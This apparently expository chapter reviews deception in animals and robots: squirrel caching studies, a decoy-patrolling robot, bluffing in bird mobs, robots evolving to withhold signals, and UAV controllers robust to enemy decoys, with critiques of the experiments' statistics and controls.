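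Hopewell and colleagues tested what squirrels learn from watching each other. Six captive squirrels watched a trained squirrel take a nut from one of two covered pots. The experimenters then put a nut in the same pot for three squirrels and in the other pot for the other three. Over 100 trials each, the squirrels that had to choose the other pot were right more often. A new group of six learned both rules about equally well when a piece of card, rather than a squirrel, marked the pot. The researchers had predicted that squirrels would do better at choosing the other pot after watching a squirrel, because squirrels store one item in each hole, so a hole that another squirrel has just emptied is not worth visiting.

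The University of Exeter announced this as the first study to show that grey squirrels learn from observing others. But the squirrels watched another squirrel remove food, so the study did not test whether they can learn from watching one bury it, as a thief must.

Jayne tested burial directly, with four captive squirrels. One squirrel watched through wire mesh while another buried hazelnuts in trays of sawdust. The trays had 32 compartments, and Jayne had covered either the front half or the back half, so all the nuts went into the other half. She then let the watcher in to search. In some trials a curtain had blocked its view but the nuts were still there, so it could rely only on smell. In others it had seen the burial, but she had removed the nuts and mixed the sawdust to spread the scent.

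A squirrel searching at random would start in the correct half of the trays 50% of the time. Squirrels started there in 10 of 12 trials when they could only smell the nuts, 4 of 12 when they had only watched, and 6 of 12 when they had both kinds of information. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.071), but squirrels with a good memory for other squirrels' stores would have shown the opposite pattern.

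Four animals are too few to rule out such a memory. The squirrels that had only watched were also searching for nuts that were no longer there, which may have taught them to rely on smell. Jayne concludes that squirrels probably guard against rivals that see a nut being buried and take it at once. This would fit the sightings of squirrels watching from trees.

None of these studies tested whether a false burial fools another squirrel. The thieves in Steele's study were people, who are poor at smelling acorns through soil. A squirrel might smell that a hole is empty and move on, though Jayne cites older work in which captive grey squirrels preferred visual cues to smell when looking for hidden food.

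### From false burials to false patrols

Shim and Arkin cite the 2008 squirrel study for a different behaviour. In their account, a tree squirrel patrols the food it has stored, but if a competitor is nearby, the squirrel visits several empty sites instead. After the competitor leaves, the squirrel moves its food if any has been stolen. Shim gives the same account on her project page, *Bio-inspired Robot Deception*, and writes that the squirrels visit empty sites with "the apparent intent to mislead the raider".

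Neither Jayne's summary of the study nor the interviews with Steele and Halkin mention a patrol of this kind. They describe squirrels making false burials during the same bout of activity as real ones. Steele came closest to describing a patrol when he told Newman that squirrels in one crowded area moved each store after about three days, perhaps to refresh their memory of where it was.

The robot's tactic is a loose adaptation of the squirrel's. A squirrel digs and covers a hole, whereas the robot drives to a place and waits. The squirrel also makes its false burials around a real one, so a watcher may see both and has to guess which hole holds the nut. The robot instead tries to show its rival only empty sites.

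Another difference is that a squirrel puts one nut in each hole, while the robot piles up items in a few places, which is closer to keeping several larders. This affects the rest of the design because the robot stops for longer at fuller stores and its rival looks for long stops. A squirrel with one nut in every hole would have no reason to stay longer at any one of them.

Shim and Arkin acknowledge that they made the robot equally likely to visit each empty site because no data existed on how squirrels choose, whereas an earlier model of wolf packs from the same laboratory had used field observations. More importantly, even conclusive evidence that false burials work for squirrels would not show that false patrols work for the robot, so the patrols need to be tested separately.

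### Caching, patrolling and decoy patrol

While caching, the robot wanders until it sees a yellow object, which it treats as food and picks up. It then chooses one of its storage places at random, using probabilities the designer set, and drops the object there.

On a true patrol, the robot waits for a while at each store. If its camera detects the colour that marks the competitor, it switches to a decoy patrol and waits at each of the empty sites instead. It returns to its real stores when it can no longer see the colour.

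The robot therefore decides whether to deceive solely by detecting a patch of colour. It does not check whether the competitor is facing it, has already found a store, or would steal from one. Shim and Arkin also gave it no state for moving its food after a theft, although they list this as something squirrels do.

### Choosing the next store

The robot visits fuller stores more often. From its current site, the probability of going to another site is

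(items at that site) / (total items at all sites except the current one).

The total excludes the current site because the robot always has to leave it. Shim and Arkin use an example with 10 items at site 1 and one item each at sites 2 and 3. From site 2, the other sites hold 10 + 1 = 11 items, so the robot goes to site 1 with probability 10/11 and to site 3 with probability 1/11. From site 1, the other sites hold one item each, so the robot is equally likely to go to either.

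| Robot is at | Goes to site 1 | Goes to site 2 | Goes to site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of patrol | 10/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Site 1 (10 items) | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Site 2 (1 item) | 10/11 | – | 1/11 |
| Site 3 (1 item) | 10/11 | 1/11 | – |

To choose its next site, the robot draws a random number between 0 and 1. From site 2, it goes to site 1 if the number is below 10/11, or about 0.91, and to site 3 otherwise.

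A misprint in the formula in Shim and Arkin's 2014 report leaves the destination out of the total instead of the current site. This would make the probability of going from site 2 to site 1 equal to 10 / (1 + 1) = 5, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The corrected version of the 2012 paper has the right formula.

The robot waits one second at a site for every item there, so it waits 10 seconds at site 1 and one second at each of the others. Site 1 holds 83% of the items. Over a long patrol it gets only about 48% of the robot's visits, because the robot can never choose it twice in a row, but it gets about 90% of the waiting time. Anyone who timed the robot's stops for a few minutes could tell where most of the items were.

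### The pilferer robot

The rival, or pilferer robot, uses the same clue. It wanders until it finds the squirrel robot, then times how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. If the stop exceeds a threshold, the pilferer treats the place as a store and drives there to steal. In the laboratory version, it then checks for the colour that marks a store. If the store is real, it reports a find. Otherwise, it goes back to wandering.

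Shim and Arkin set the threshold at three seconds for the laboratory test. With stores of 10, 1 and 1 items, a pilferer with that threshold would detect only the largest store, because the robot waits just one second at each of the others. The rule therefore protects small stores even without deception.

Under this rule, a one-second decoy stop at an empty site would have no effect on this pilferer, so the squirrel robot has to wait long enough to pass the threshold. Shim and Arkin write in the 2014 report that they set the waiting time empirically, but they give no figure. A table in the 2012 paper bases it on "the inverted probabilities of true patrol", a phrase they do not explain.

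The same researchers built both robots, so the squirrel robot's signal exactly matches the rule the pilferer uses to find food. The pilferer treats a long stop as a sign of food, and the squirrel robot makes long stops where there is none. The pilferer does not account for deception and cannot remember which places were empty.

### Thirty simulated runs

Shim and Arkin first tested the behaviour in MissionLab, the simulator that Wagner and Arkin had used for hide-and-seek. They scattered food items around a map and chose three places for real stores and three for empty ones. They ran the simulation 30 times with decoy patrol and 30 times without it, and measured how long the pilferer took to start stealing from a real store.

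The average was 10.4 minutes with deception and 7.69 minutes without, a delay of about 2.7 minutes, or 35%. Individual runs varied a good deal, with standard deviations of 3.04 and 2.91 minutes, but a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0009). The published averages and standard deviations give nearly the same p-value and a 95% confidence interval for the delay of roughly 1.2 to 4.2 minutes.

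Shim and Arkin list the times for the first ten pairs of runs. The squirrel robot kept its food longer with deception in seven of them. In the third pair, however, the pilferer beat the deceptive robot in 5.92 minutes and the honest one in 10.82. Deception helped on average in this simulation, but luck could easily outweigh it in any one pair.

The pilferer in the test kept searching until it found a store, so the results measure how long the squirrel robot delayed it, not whether a pilferer would ever give up. A few extra minutes could be useful to a robot guarding supplies until help arrives, but if no help is coming, the robot still loses its supplies.

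### Two real robots

For the 2014 report, Shim and Arkin moved the behaviour to two Pioneers, which are wheeled research robots. The squirrel robot had a 360-degree camera. Two blue baskets marked its real stores, and three yellow cones marked the empty sites. The researchers left out the caching stage and assumed the food was already in the baskets.

With only two real stores, the robot drove back and forth between them. The rule that favours fuller stores had no role, so only the simulation tested it.

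In the first of two laboratory phases, an experimenter drove the competitor by remote control towards the squirrel robot. When the squirrel robot detected the orange ball on top of the competitor, it left its real stores and began visiting the cones. This showed that the switch to decoy patrol worked on a real machine, but it didn't test deception, because the experimenter knew where the stores were.

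In the second phase, the pilferer drove itself. An external camera tracked the green cones on the squirrel robot, and a computer timed the robot's stops and signaled the pilferer when one had lasted more than three seconds. Shim and Arkin set time limits of one to ten minutes and, for each limit, counted how many times out of five runs the pilferer found a real store in time.

The pilferer's results against the deceptive and honest robots differed at only two of the ten time limits. With three minutes, it succeeded in two runs against the deceptive robot and five against the honest one. With four minutes, it succeeded in three and five runs respectively. Against either robot, it succeeded in no runs with one minute, two runs with two minutes, all five runs with five minutes, and every run with longer limits.

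These counts imply that deception delayed the average theft from about two minutes to about three. Deception made no visible difference to the quickest thefts, since the pilferer succeeded twice by the two-minute limit in both conditions. Shim and Arkin don't explain how the pilferer found real stores despite the decoys. The pilferer may have timed a stop at a basket before the squirrel robot noticed it.

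Shim and Arkin report no significance test for this experiment. Their description suggests five new runs for each of the ten time limits, or 50 runs in each condition. In that case, chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about 6% of the time if deception had no effect. If they instead timed a single set of five runs against all ten limits, the figure would be about 14%. The laboratory result is in the same direction as the simulation result, but on its own it is weak evidence that the decoys caused any delay.

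### Two fitted curves in the wrong columns

Shim and Arkin based their conclusion on curves fitted to the counts. Each curve has the form y = α + βe^(cx), where x is the time limit in minutes and y is the number of thefts out of five. Both curves level off at 5, and c determines how quickly they get there. The report pairs these equations with the two conditions:

- with deception, y = 5 − 12.86e^(−0.9x)
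- without deception, y = 5 − 8.06e^(−0.45x)

The counts show that the equations are printed in the wrong columns. The equation printed for the deceptive robot rises faster, which would mean that deception helped the thief.

| Time limit (minutes) | Thefts with deception | Thefts without deception | 5 − 12.86e^(−0.9x) | 5 − 8.06e^(−0.45x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
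| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

At the three-minute limit, the equation printed for the deceptive robot predicts 4.1 thefts, but the pilferer succeeded twice against that robot and five times against the honest one. Swapping the two robots' equations reduces the total squared error over all ten time limits from about 15.6 to about 4.3.

The "convergence rates" printed below the equations confirm the mistake. Shim and Arkin define the rate as 1/c and give −2.2188 with deception and −1.1035 without. But 1/(−0.9) is about −1.11 and 1/(−0.45) is about −2.22, so each rate matches the equation in the other column. The rates are in the correct columns, and the conclusion that the deceptive robot protected its stores for longer agrees with the counts.

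The corrected curves suggest that thefts approached their maximum about half as fast with deception. This estimate comes from the same counts as the one-minute delay, though it sounds more impressive. The whole difference between the curves depends on the five extra thefts from the honest robot at three and four minutes.

### The missing control

Both experiments compared a deceptive robot with an honest one that kept stopping at its real stores in full view of a thief. The honest robot was a very easy target, because the thief only had to follow it and wait for a long stop.

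When the deceptive robot sees the pilferer, it stops visiting its real stores and starts visiting empty ones. Either change could delay a theft. Shim and Arkin attribute the delay to deception, but a robot that merely stayed away from its stores while a rival was watching might have gained just as much time. Their own survey of animal deception describes chimpanzees that avoid moving directly towards fruit they have found. This hides the fruit's location from competitors without pointing them to the wrong place.

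An invented example shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose the pilferer encounters the squirrel robot once a minute. With an honest robot, it sees a long stop at a real store in half of these encounters, so it finds a store in two minutes on average. A silent robot stays away from its stores when it notices the pilferer, but one time in four it notices too late, so the average rises to four minutes. The deceptive robot reveals a store just as often, but in each safe encounter it sends the pilferer on a wasted trip of half a minute. On average, three safe encounters come before the pilferer finds a store, which brings the average time to 5.5 minutes.

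In this example, deception appears to gain 3.5 minutes over honesty, but two of those minutes come from silence and only 1.5 from the decoys. An experiment that compared only the honest robot and the deceptive one would measure the total gain but could not show how much came from each. With shorter trips, the decoys would contribute almost nothing.

Decoys could even make things worse. A pilferer that drives off to inspect an empty site may leave the squirrel robot's view, and the squirrel robot then returns to its real stores. If the pilferer comes back during one of these visits, it may see a real store. A robot that didn't use decoys would have stayed away from its stores for as long as the pilferer was nearby.

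For a fair comparison, a silent robot would have to keep moving when it saw the pilferer, staying away from its stores and never stopping for more than three seconds. This pilferer treats any longer stop as a sign of food, so freezing beside a store would give the store away, and freezing in the open would accidentally create a decoy. If decoy patrol protected the food for longer than the silent robot did, the extra time would be the effect of the false signal.

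It is also unclear why the squirrel robot patrols at all. It does not chase the pilferer away, and Shim and Arkin score it only on how long its food lasts. The pilferer investigates only places where it has seen the squirrel robot stop, so a silent robot that never returned to its stores would never lead the pilferer to them. For real guards, visiting supplies has benefits such as noticing a theft early or driving off a thief. An experiment in which patrols had benefits like these could measure whether decoys let a robot keep visiting its stores at less risk.

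## Bluffing birds and evolved signals as models for robots

The squirrel robot uses a tactic taken from accounts of an animal's behavior. Biology offers two other ways to find deceptive tactics. A designer can start from a theory of when animals bluff and work out when bluffing would benefit a robot. *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and Its Role in Bio-inspired Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Davis and Arkin, 2012) takes this approach with desert birds. A designer can also let robots compete over many simulated generations and see whether misleading signals appear.

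### Why a costly signal tends to be honest

Animals with conflicting interests often respond to each other's signals, which is puzzling if lying has no drawback. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle as an explanation. Under this principle, a signal stays honest if strong animals can bear the burden and weak animals would lose more by sending it than they would gain. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modelled the idea mathematically and proved that, under fairly general conditions, such signalling is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no animal can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

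Suppose that a bird gains 3 points if it approaches a predator and the predator takes it for a strong bird and leaves it alone. A strong bird loses 1 point by approaching, and a weak bird loses 4 because it is slower to escape if something goes wrong. The strong bird comes out 2 points ahead and the weak bird 1 point behind, so only strong birds approach, and the predator is right to believe them. The signal stays honest because weak birds lose more than strong ones. If every bird lost 4 points by approaching, none would do it, and if every bird lost 1 point, they all would and the predator would learn nothing.

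In 1993 Johnstone and Grafen argued that signals need only be honest on average. In the example, suppose a few weak birds live close to cover and lose only 2 points by approaching, so they gain a point overall by bluffing. The predator loses 5 points when it attacks a strong bird and gains 10 when it attacks a weak one. If one approaching bird in ten is bluffing, an attack yields 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points on average, so the predator should still keep away. Attacking becomes worthwhile once more than a third of the approaching birds are bluffers. Bluffing can therefore persist, but only while it is fairly rare.

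Biologists disagree about how much of animal signalling the handicap principle explains. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues note in *Honest signalling made simple* that the usual models have attracted several lines of criticism. One rival explanation is that some signals are honest because weak animals physically cannot produce them. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry distinguish these from signals that are merely too costly to fake in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*. The distinction matters for robots because a small robot may be able to broadcast a threat it cannot carry out, but it cannot produce a signal that requires being heavy.

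### A weak bird in the mob

Arabian babblers are small birds that live in the Israeli desert and have many predators. They defend themselves by mobbing, which means harassing a predator as a group until it gives up. Davis and Arkin simulated mobbing and asked when a bird in poor condition should join in. Joining signals that the bird is strong, but the predator would probably catch it in an attack.

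Arkin summarises the results in his 2012 overview. The predator flees once the mob is large enough to frustrate it. If bluffers bring the mob up to that size, bluffing is the best strategy, because the predator leaves without attacking. The predator attacks smaller mobs, and complete honesty then gives the lowest death rate because the penalty for bluffing is high. When Davis and Arkin lowered that penalty, adding bluffers could reduce the death rate even when the predator attacked.

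Arkin reports these findings without death rates or mob sizes, but another invented example shows why they are plausible. Suppose a predator flees from a mob of six birds but attacks a smaller one, choosing its target at random. An attack on a strong bird succeeds 10% of the time, and an attack on a weak bird succeeds 60% of the time. There are four strong birds and two weak ones.

| Mob | Predator | Chance that a bird dies | Average risk per mob member |
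|---|---|---|---|
| 4 strong | Attacks | 10% | 2.5% |
| 4 strong, 1 weak | Attacks | 20% | 4% |
| 4 strong, 2 weak | Flees | 0% | 0% |

Adding one bluffer doubles the chance of a death, but adding a second reduces that chance to zero. If the predator caught weak birds only 15% of the time, a single bluffer would lower the average risk from 2.5% to 2.2%, because the attack could fall on any of five birds instead of four. This dilution may explain why less risky bluffing helped in Davis and Arkin's simulation.

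The threshold result follows almost directly from the assumption that a predator flees from a mob of a certain size. The threshold also makes coordination important. If the two weak birds each toss a coin to decide whether to join, only one of them joins half the time. The overall chance of a death is 0.5 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 12.5%, which is worse than the 10% if both stay away. Robots that bluff this way would need to know how many allies are coming and how many the enemy will tolerate. The second number is harder to obtain, because an enemy has no reason to reveal it.

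Even counting allies depends on communication. *Go Big or Go Home* (Sanoubari, 2026) reports a 2019 student project in which small simulated robots avoided a light, which stood for a predator, until another robot answered their call for help, and then drove at it. Within a minute, every robot had joined the mob in all 20 runs with unlimited call range, in seven of 20 when calls carried half the length of the arena, and in none when they carried a tenth of it. The calls were all honest and the light could neither flee nor attack, so the project did not test bluffing. It does show that limited call range can easily leave a mob short of members, which is the worst case for a bluffer.

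The extent to which a weak babbler deceives the predator is also debatable. If the predator leaves because of the commotion, the weak bird has contributed real noise. *Do Arabian babblers play mixed strategies in a “volunteer's dilemma”?* describes a related behaviour in which babblers that hear an alarm either hide or call towards an approaching raptor. By calling, the birds show the raptor that they have seen it, which even a weak bird can do truthfully, and enough calls will probably dissuade it from attacking.

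A Georgia Tech (2014) feature compares the weak bird with a robot that is low on power or out of ammunition. Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that a threatened robot might pretend to be able to fight, since honesty about its abilities could lead to its capture or destruction. The bluff is clearer in this military version, because an enemy that retreats is mistaken about the robot's weapons. But soldiers might fire at an apparently armed robot from a distance, whereas the simulated predator can only attack a mob or leave. In 2012 Arkin said that his group was transferring the simulation to real robots for further evaluation.

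### Robots that evolved their own signals

Davis and Arkin decided in advance that weak birds could bluff, then calculated when they should. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) gave each robot a light and let selection determine how the robots used it.

They simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres across. A food source was near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could see them from anywhere but could not tell them apart until it drove onto the coloured paper underneath. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The light used no energy, but a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place there, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

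A small neural network controlled each robot. It had ten inputs: one for food, one for poison, and eight for the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Three outputs set the speeds of the two tracks and switched the blue light on or off. Every input connected directly to every output, and the robot's artificial genome stored the strengths of these 30 connections. The first generation had random genomes, so its robots moved and flashed at random.

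Each colony had ten one-minute trials. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for every twentieth of a second at the poison. Floreano and colleagues then selected 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, recombined and mutated their genomes, and formed 100 new colonies. They repeated this for 500 generations.

They varied two things:

- **Selection.** Under individual selection, the parents were the 200 highest-scoring robots. Under colony selection, they were all the robots in the 20 best colonies, including those that had scored badly themselves.
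- **Relatedness.** A colony consisted either of ten robots with identical genomes or of ten robots drawn at random from the new generation.

Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four resulting combinations 20 times, starting from new random genomes each time, and ran matching controls with the blue lights disabled.

In three of the four combinations, colonies that could use the light collected more food than the controls. With identical robots and colony selection, the robots evolved to light up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in eight. They approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling runs and avoided it in seven of the eight poison-signalling runs. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0, but no colony in this treatment switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal before the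 others changed their response would have sent them the wrong way.

### The unrelated robots

When the robots were unrelated and selected individually, the light made colonies perform significantly worse than the controls. In all 20 runs, the robots tended to shine the light when they were far from the food. In 17 runs, they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues tested this by placing a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary, lit robot and checking whether it moved closer.

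This result required both unrelated robots and individual selection. Unrelated robots evolved helpful signals under colony selection, where a robot could become a parent because its colony did well. Identical robots evolved helpful signals under individual selection, since any robot they helped carried the same genes. But an unrelated robot selected on its own score gained nothing by leading others to the food, and it risked losing its place there.

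Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots kept approaching a light that rivals shone in the wrong places because the attraction had begun earlier, by accident. In the early generations the robots flashed at random, and once they could find food they gathered around it. If eight of ten robots are at the food and each is lit half the time, an average of four lights shine at the food and one shines elsewhere. Following blue light was therefore a good way to find food, and selection favoured robots that did so. Shining the light in the wrong place became advantageous only later. Attraction to blue light fell significantly over the last 200 generations, which fits this account.

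Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested the first part of the explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* by forcing robots to flash at random half the time and letting the rest of their behaviour evolve. Blue light was brighter near the food in every generation after the second, and the robots were attracted to it from about the tenth.

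### Why the robots never completely hid the food

Mitri and colleagues then let the flashing evolve too, with unrelated robots and individual selection. They measured how much the light gave away by ranking the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to darkest and recording how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are those four proportions, the information index is

I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p log p.

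H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H_max is its value when the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters. The index is 0 if blue light reveals nothing about the food and 1 if it reveals the direction perfectly.

The index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. If the food was equally likely to be in each of the three darker quarters, this value would mean that it was in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The crowding that followed put robots that lit up at the food at a disadvantage. The robots began to light up there less, and the index fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

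But the index never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light up to generation 500. Mitri and colleagues explain this as a feedback between signallers and followers. While the light is informative, robots follow it closely, so a robot that lights up at the food soon has to compete for it, and selection against its genes is strong. As more robots stop lighting up at the food, the light becomes less informative and robots respond to it less, so a robot that still lights up there loses very little. Eventually selection removes such robots only as fast as mutation produces new ones.

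The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. If it is right, selection against lighting up should be stronger when robots respond more strongly to light. Mitri and colleagues found this correlation, but it was weak (0.13 on average) and significant in only 11 of the 20 runs. They also cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250. As expected, robots then lit up less at the food, 8% of the time instead of 12%. But the information index did not change significantly, because robots with fewer harmful mutations were better at finding food and crowded around it more densely. Mutation therefore explains some of the remaining light, but crowding also matters, since eight robots at the food that each light up 12% of the time still produce about one light there on average.

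The robots also did not settle on one strategy. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light instead of towards it. Johnstone and Grafen argued that some dishonesty is possible when signallers use several strategies at once. These robots developed such a mix without anyone designing it.

The 2009 results also raise doubts about the word "deceptive" in the 2007 paper. Floreano and colleagues suggested that robots shone their lights far from the food to draw rivals away. If so, selection should have raised the rate of flashing far from the food above its initial 50%. Mitri and colleagues instead describe a general decline in flashing, steepest near the food, and write of robots concealing information. The robots may simply have evolved to turn off their lights while feeding and kept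 some of their original random flashing elsewhere. The squirrel robot's trials had the same ambiguity between keeping quiet and sending a false signal. An experimenter could separate the two by switching off the evolved robots' lights everywhere except at the food. If luring mattered, more rivals would then reach the food.

### Programmed, calculated and evolved tactics

A programmed tactic is the easiest to inspect. Anyone can read the squirrel robot's rules, but they don't explain the decoy visits, and the robot will follow them even when they don't help. A signalling model gives a reason for the deception. Davis and Arkin's simulation indicates when a weak robot should join the mob, if the designer can estimate the enemy's threshold and the harm a failed bluff would do. If those estimates are wrong, the robot may join a mob that is too small.

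Evolution can produce the tactic without a designer having to think of it, which is the step Wagner and Arkin could not automate. But Floreano and colleagues still supplied the light, the scoring rule and a food source with too little room for everyone, which together made hiding the food worthwhile. Each run took 500 generations of 100 colonies, with ten one-minute trials per colony. That is 500,000 minutes, or nearly a year of arena time, which is practical only in simulation. Floreano and colleagues then copied an evolved genome into real robots and saw the same behaviour, although their photograph shows robots lighting up around the food, which is the cooperative signal.

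The squirrel robot's pilferer never learned, and Davis and Arkin's predator fled at a fixed point. In the evolved populations, selection also acted on the robots that saw the signals, and they came to rely less on blue light as it became less informative. A tactic that survives 500 generations against opponents that adapt has passed a harder test than either Georgia Tech tactic, though the surviving robots mostly just withheld the signal.

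The evolved robots competed with members of their own colony, whereas Arkin's group wanted robots to mislead an enemy. When unrelated robots were selected individually, they withheld information from one another, and the colony collected less food than it would have without lights. An engineer who wants a team to mislead an opponent would have to score the whole team against that opponent, because scoring each robot separately could produce robots that hide information from their teammates.

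## Controlling uncrewed aircraft against an enemy that uses decoys

The evolved robots took many generations to rely less on a light as it became less informative. A computer that directs combat aircraft has to decide within a single battle how far to trust its sensors, while the enemy may be manipulating what the sensors detect. McEneaney and Singh compared three controllers that make this decision in different ways.

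### Two aircraft, two roads and four tanks

In the simulated game, Blue has two uncrewed combat aircraft and a valuable site to protect. Red has four ground units, such as tanks, and two roads leading to the site. Red captures the site if one real tank reaches it before the game ends. The aircraft try to destroy the tanks on the way, and the tanks cannot shoot back.

At the end, Blue loses 1 point for each surviving tank and 20 points if Red has captured the site, for a total loss of 0 to 24 points. Blue loses 21 points if a single tank survives and reaches the site, but only 3 if three tanks survive without reaching it. Blue's worst mistake is therefore to leave a road open. An aircraft needs at least two time steps to move from one road to the other, which may be too long to correct a wrong choice.

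Blue gets only a count of the units its sensors detect on each road. Red, which sees everything, can lower the count on one road with stealth and raise it on the other with decoys. In the position McEneaney and Singh illustrate, Red has three tanks left after two time steps and is using stealth on the left road and a decoy on the right. Blue could hedge by keeping one aircraft over each road, but then a single aircraft might have to stop all the tanks.

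In an earlier paper, *Control for UAV operations under imperfect information* (2002), the aircraft attack instead of defending. They operate in a group of two to ten against targets protected by missile batteries, and the enemy may set up decoy radars.

### Acting on the most probable state

The naive controller uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after each observation. It then picks the most probable state and takes the action that would be best if Blue knew that state was the true one.

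This method is sensible in much of control engineering. According to the separation principle, when a system responds in proportion to its inputs and the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best possible controller estimates the state first and then acts as if the estimate were exact. The principle does not carry over to the tank game, where a small error about which road the tanks are on can make Blue lose the site.

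The earlier example with two roads shows what goes wrong, if the costs are made more detailed. Suppose that the left road is short. An attack there does some damage even if the aircraft are waiting for it, and aircraft on the right cannot get across in time. The right road is long, so aircraft waiting on the left can still cross over and limit the damage. Blue's losses are:

| | Attack on the left | Attack on the right |
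|---|---|---|
| Aircraft guard the left | 5 | 4 |
| Aircraft guard the right | 10 | 2 |

As before, both roads are equally likely at first and a report of "right" raises the belief in an attack on the right to 0.8, so the naive controller guards the right. If Red is not using decoys, guarding the right is the better choice. It loses 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points on average, while guarding the left would lose 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2.

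Now suppose Red uses decoys whenever it attacks on the left, so that the sensor reports "right" 80% of the time whichever road Red uses. The correct belief is still 0.5, and guarding the right loses 6 points on average, while guarding the left loses 4.5. The naive controller has a belief of 0.8, so it guards the right.

The naive controller would also make mistakes against an honest enemy. If a poorer sensor gave a correct probability of 0.6 for "right", the controller would guard the right at an average cost of 5.2, although guarding the left would cost only 4.4. It acts on the most probable state without accounting for the cost of being wrong.

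### Weighing probability against cost

The risk-averse controller also picks one state and acts as if it were true, but it takes the stakes into account. It picks the state i with the highest value of

log q(i) + κV(i).

Here q(i) is the belief in state i, and V(i) is the cost Blue should expect from that state if both sides knew the state and played well. κ (kappa) sets how cautious the controller is.

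In the example, V is the lowest cost in each column of the table, which is 5 for an attack on the left and 2 for an attack on the right. After a report of "right", the controller compares log 0.2 + 5κ for the left with log 0.8 + 2κ for the right. It guards the left if 3κ is greater than log 0.8 − log 0.2, which equals ln(4), so κ must exceed ln(4)/3, or about 0.46.

If κ is zero, the cost has no influence, so the controller is identical to the naive one. If κ is very large, the controller always assumes the worst possible state and ignores its observations.

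The logarithm comes from the theory of games without chance. In those games, a controller can add, for each possible state, the worst cost the enemy could have inflicted so far to the worst cost still to come, and then act as if the state with the highest total were the true one. For some systems with random noise, the logarithm of the belief replaces the cost so far. The tank game is not one of those systems, so McEneaney and Singh use the formula as a heuristic and look for a good κ by experiment.

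When two states differ in cost by d points, the controller acts on the higher-cost state unless the lower-cost one is more than e^(κd) times as likely. With κ at 0.55 and a difference of 5 points, the lower-cost state has to be about 16 times as likely. The right κ depends on the units of cost, so a designer who doubled all the points would have to halve κ.

A determined deceiver can still beat this rule by manufacturing the extra evidence it requires before the controller accepts the less damaging state. With κ at 0.5, the controller in the example guards the left after one report of "right". Two such reports raise the belief to 16/17 (about 0.94) and the threshold for κ to ln(16)/3 (about 0.92), so the controller switches to the right. Red's decoys produce two reports of "right" in a row 64% of the time.

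The formula also leaves out how much Blue loses by defending the wrong road. For an attack on the left, it uses the 5 points Blue loses if it defends the correct road, but Blue should worry about the 10 points it loses if it defends the wrong one. If V were the same for both roads, κ would have no effect, however large the loss from a mistake.

Both controllers calculate their belief from an assumption about how often Red takes each action. If the designer assumed that Red used decoys in half of its attacks on the left, a report of "right" would give a belief of about 0.62 instead of 0.8. But Red can choose to use decoys more often than the designer assumed.

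### Tracking the beliefs that Red could produce

The deception-robust controller tracks every belief that would be correct under some possible plan of Red's, rather than relying on a single assumption about Red's actions. It then chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

McEneaney, in *A Class of Tractable Partially Observed Discrete Stochastic Games*, combines ideas from two simpler problems. In a game without chance, a player who cannot see the state can record, for each possible state, the cost to the enemy of reaching it. In a problem with chance but no enemy, the player needs only a belief. When an enemy can also influence the observations, the player has to record the cost to the enemy of producing each possible belief. McEneaney calls this record the information state and writes it as I(q), where q is a belief.

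In the simplest version, Blue starts with a fixed belief that Red cannot influence, and Blue's losses are counted only at the end of the game. I(q) is then 0 for every belief that Red could have produced and minus infinity for every other belief. A worst-case controller never selects a belief with a value of minus infinity, so in practice the information state is a list of the beliefs that Red could have produced.

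In the two-road example, the list after one report of "right" has two entries. The belief in "right" should be 0.8 if Red would not have used decoys, and 0.5 if it would have. The controller calculates the average cost of each action under each belief:

| Belief in "right" | Guard the left | Guard the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no decoys) | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 (decoys) | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Worst case | 4.5 | 6.0 |

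It guards the left because that option has the lower worst-case loss, 4.5 points. With this choice, Blue loses 0.6 more points on average if Red is honest and 1.5 fewer if Red is using decoys.

After a second report of "right", the controller still guards the left, because Red could have used decoys both times and a belief of 0.5 therefore remains on the list. The risk-averse controller with κ at 0.5 would have switched by now.

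The deception-robust controller can still learn from its sensor if Red's decoys are unreliable. Suppose they make the sensor report "right" in only half of the attacks on the left. After one report of "right", the lowest belief in an attack on the right that Red could have produced is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. After two, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25), or about 0.72. Guarding the right is better once this lowest belief exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714, so the controller guards the left after one report and the right after two.

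### The calculation in a longer game

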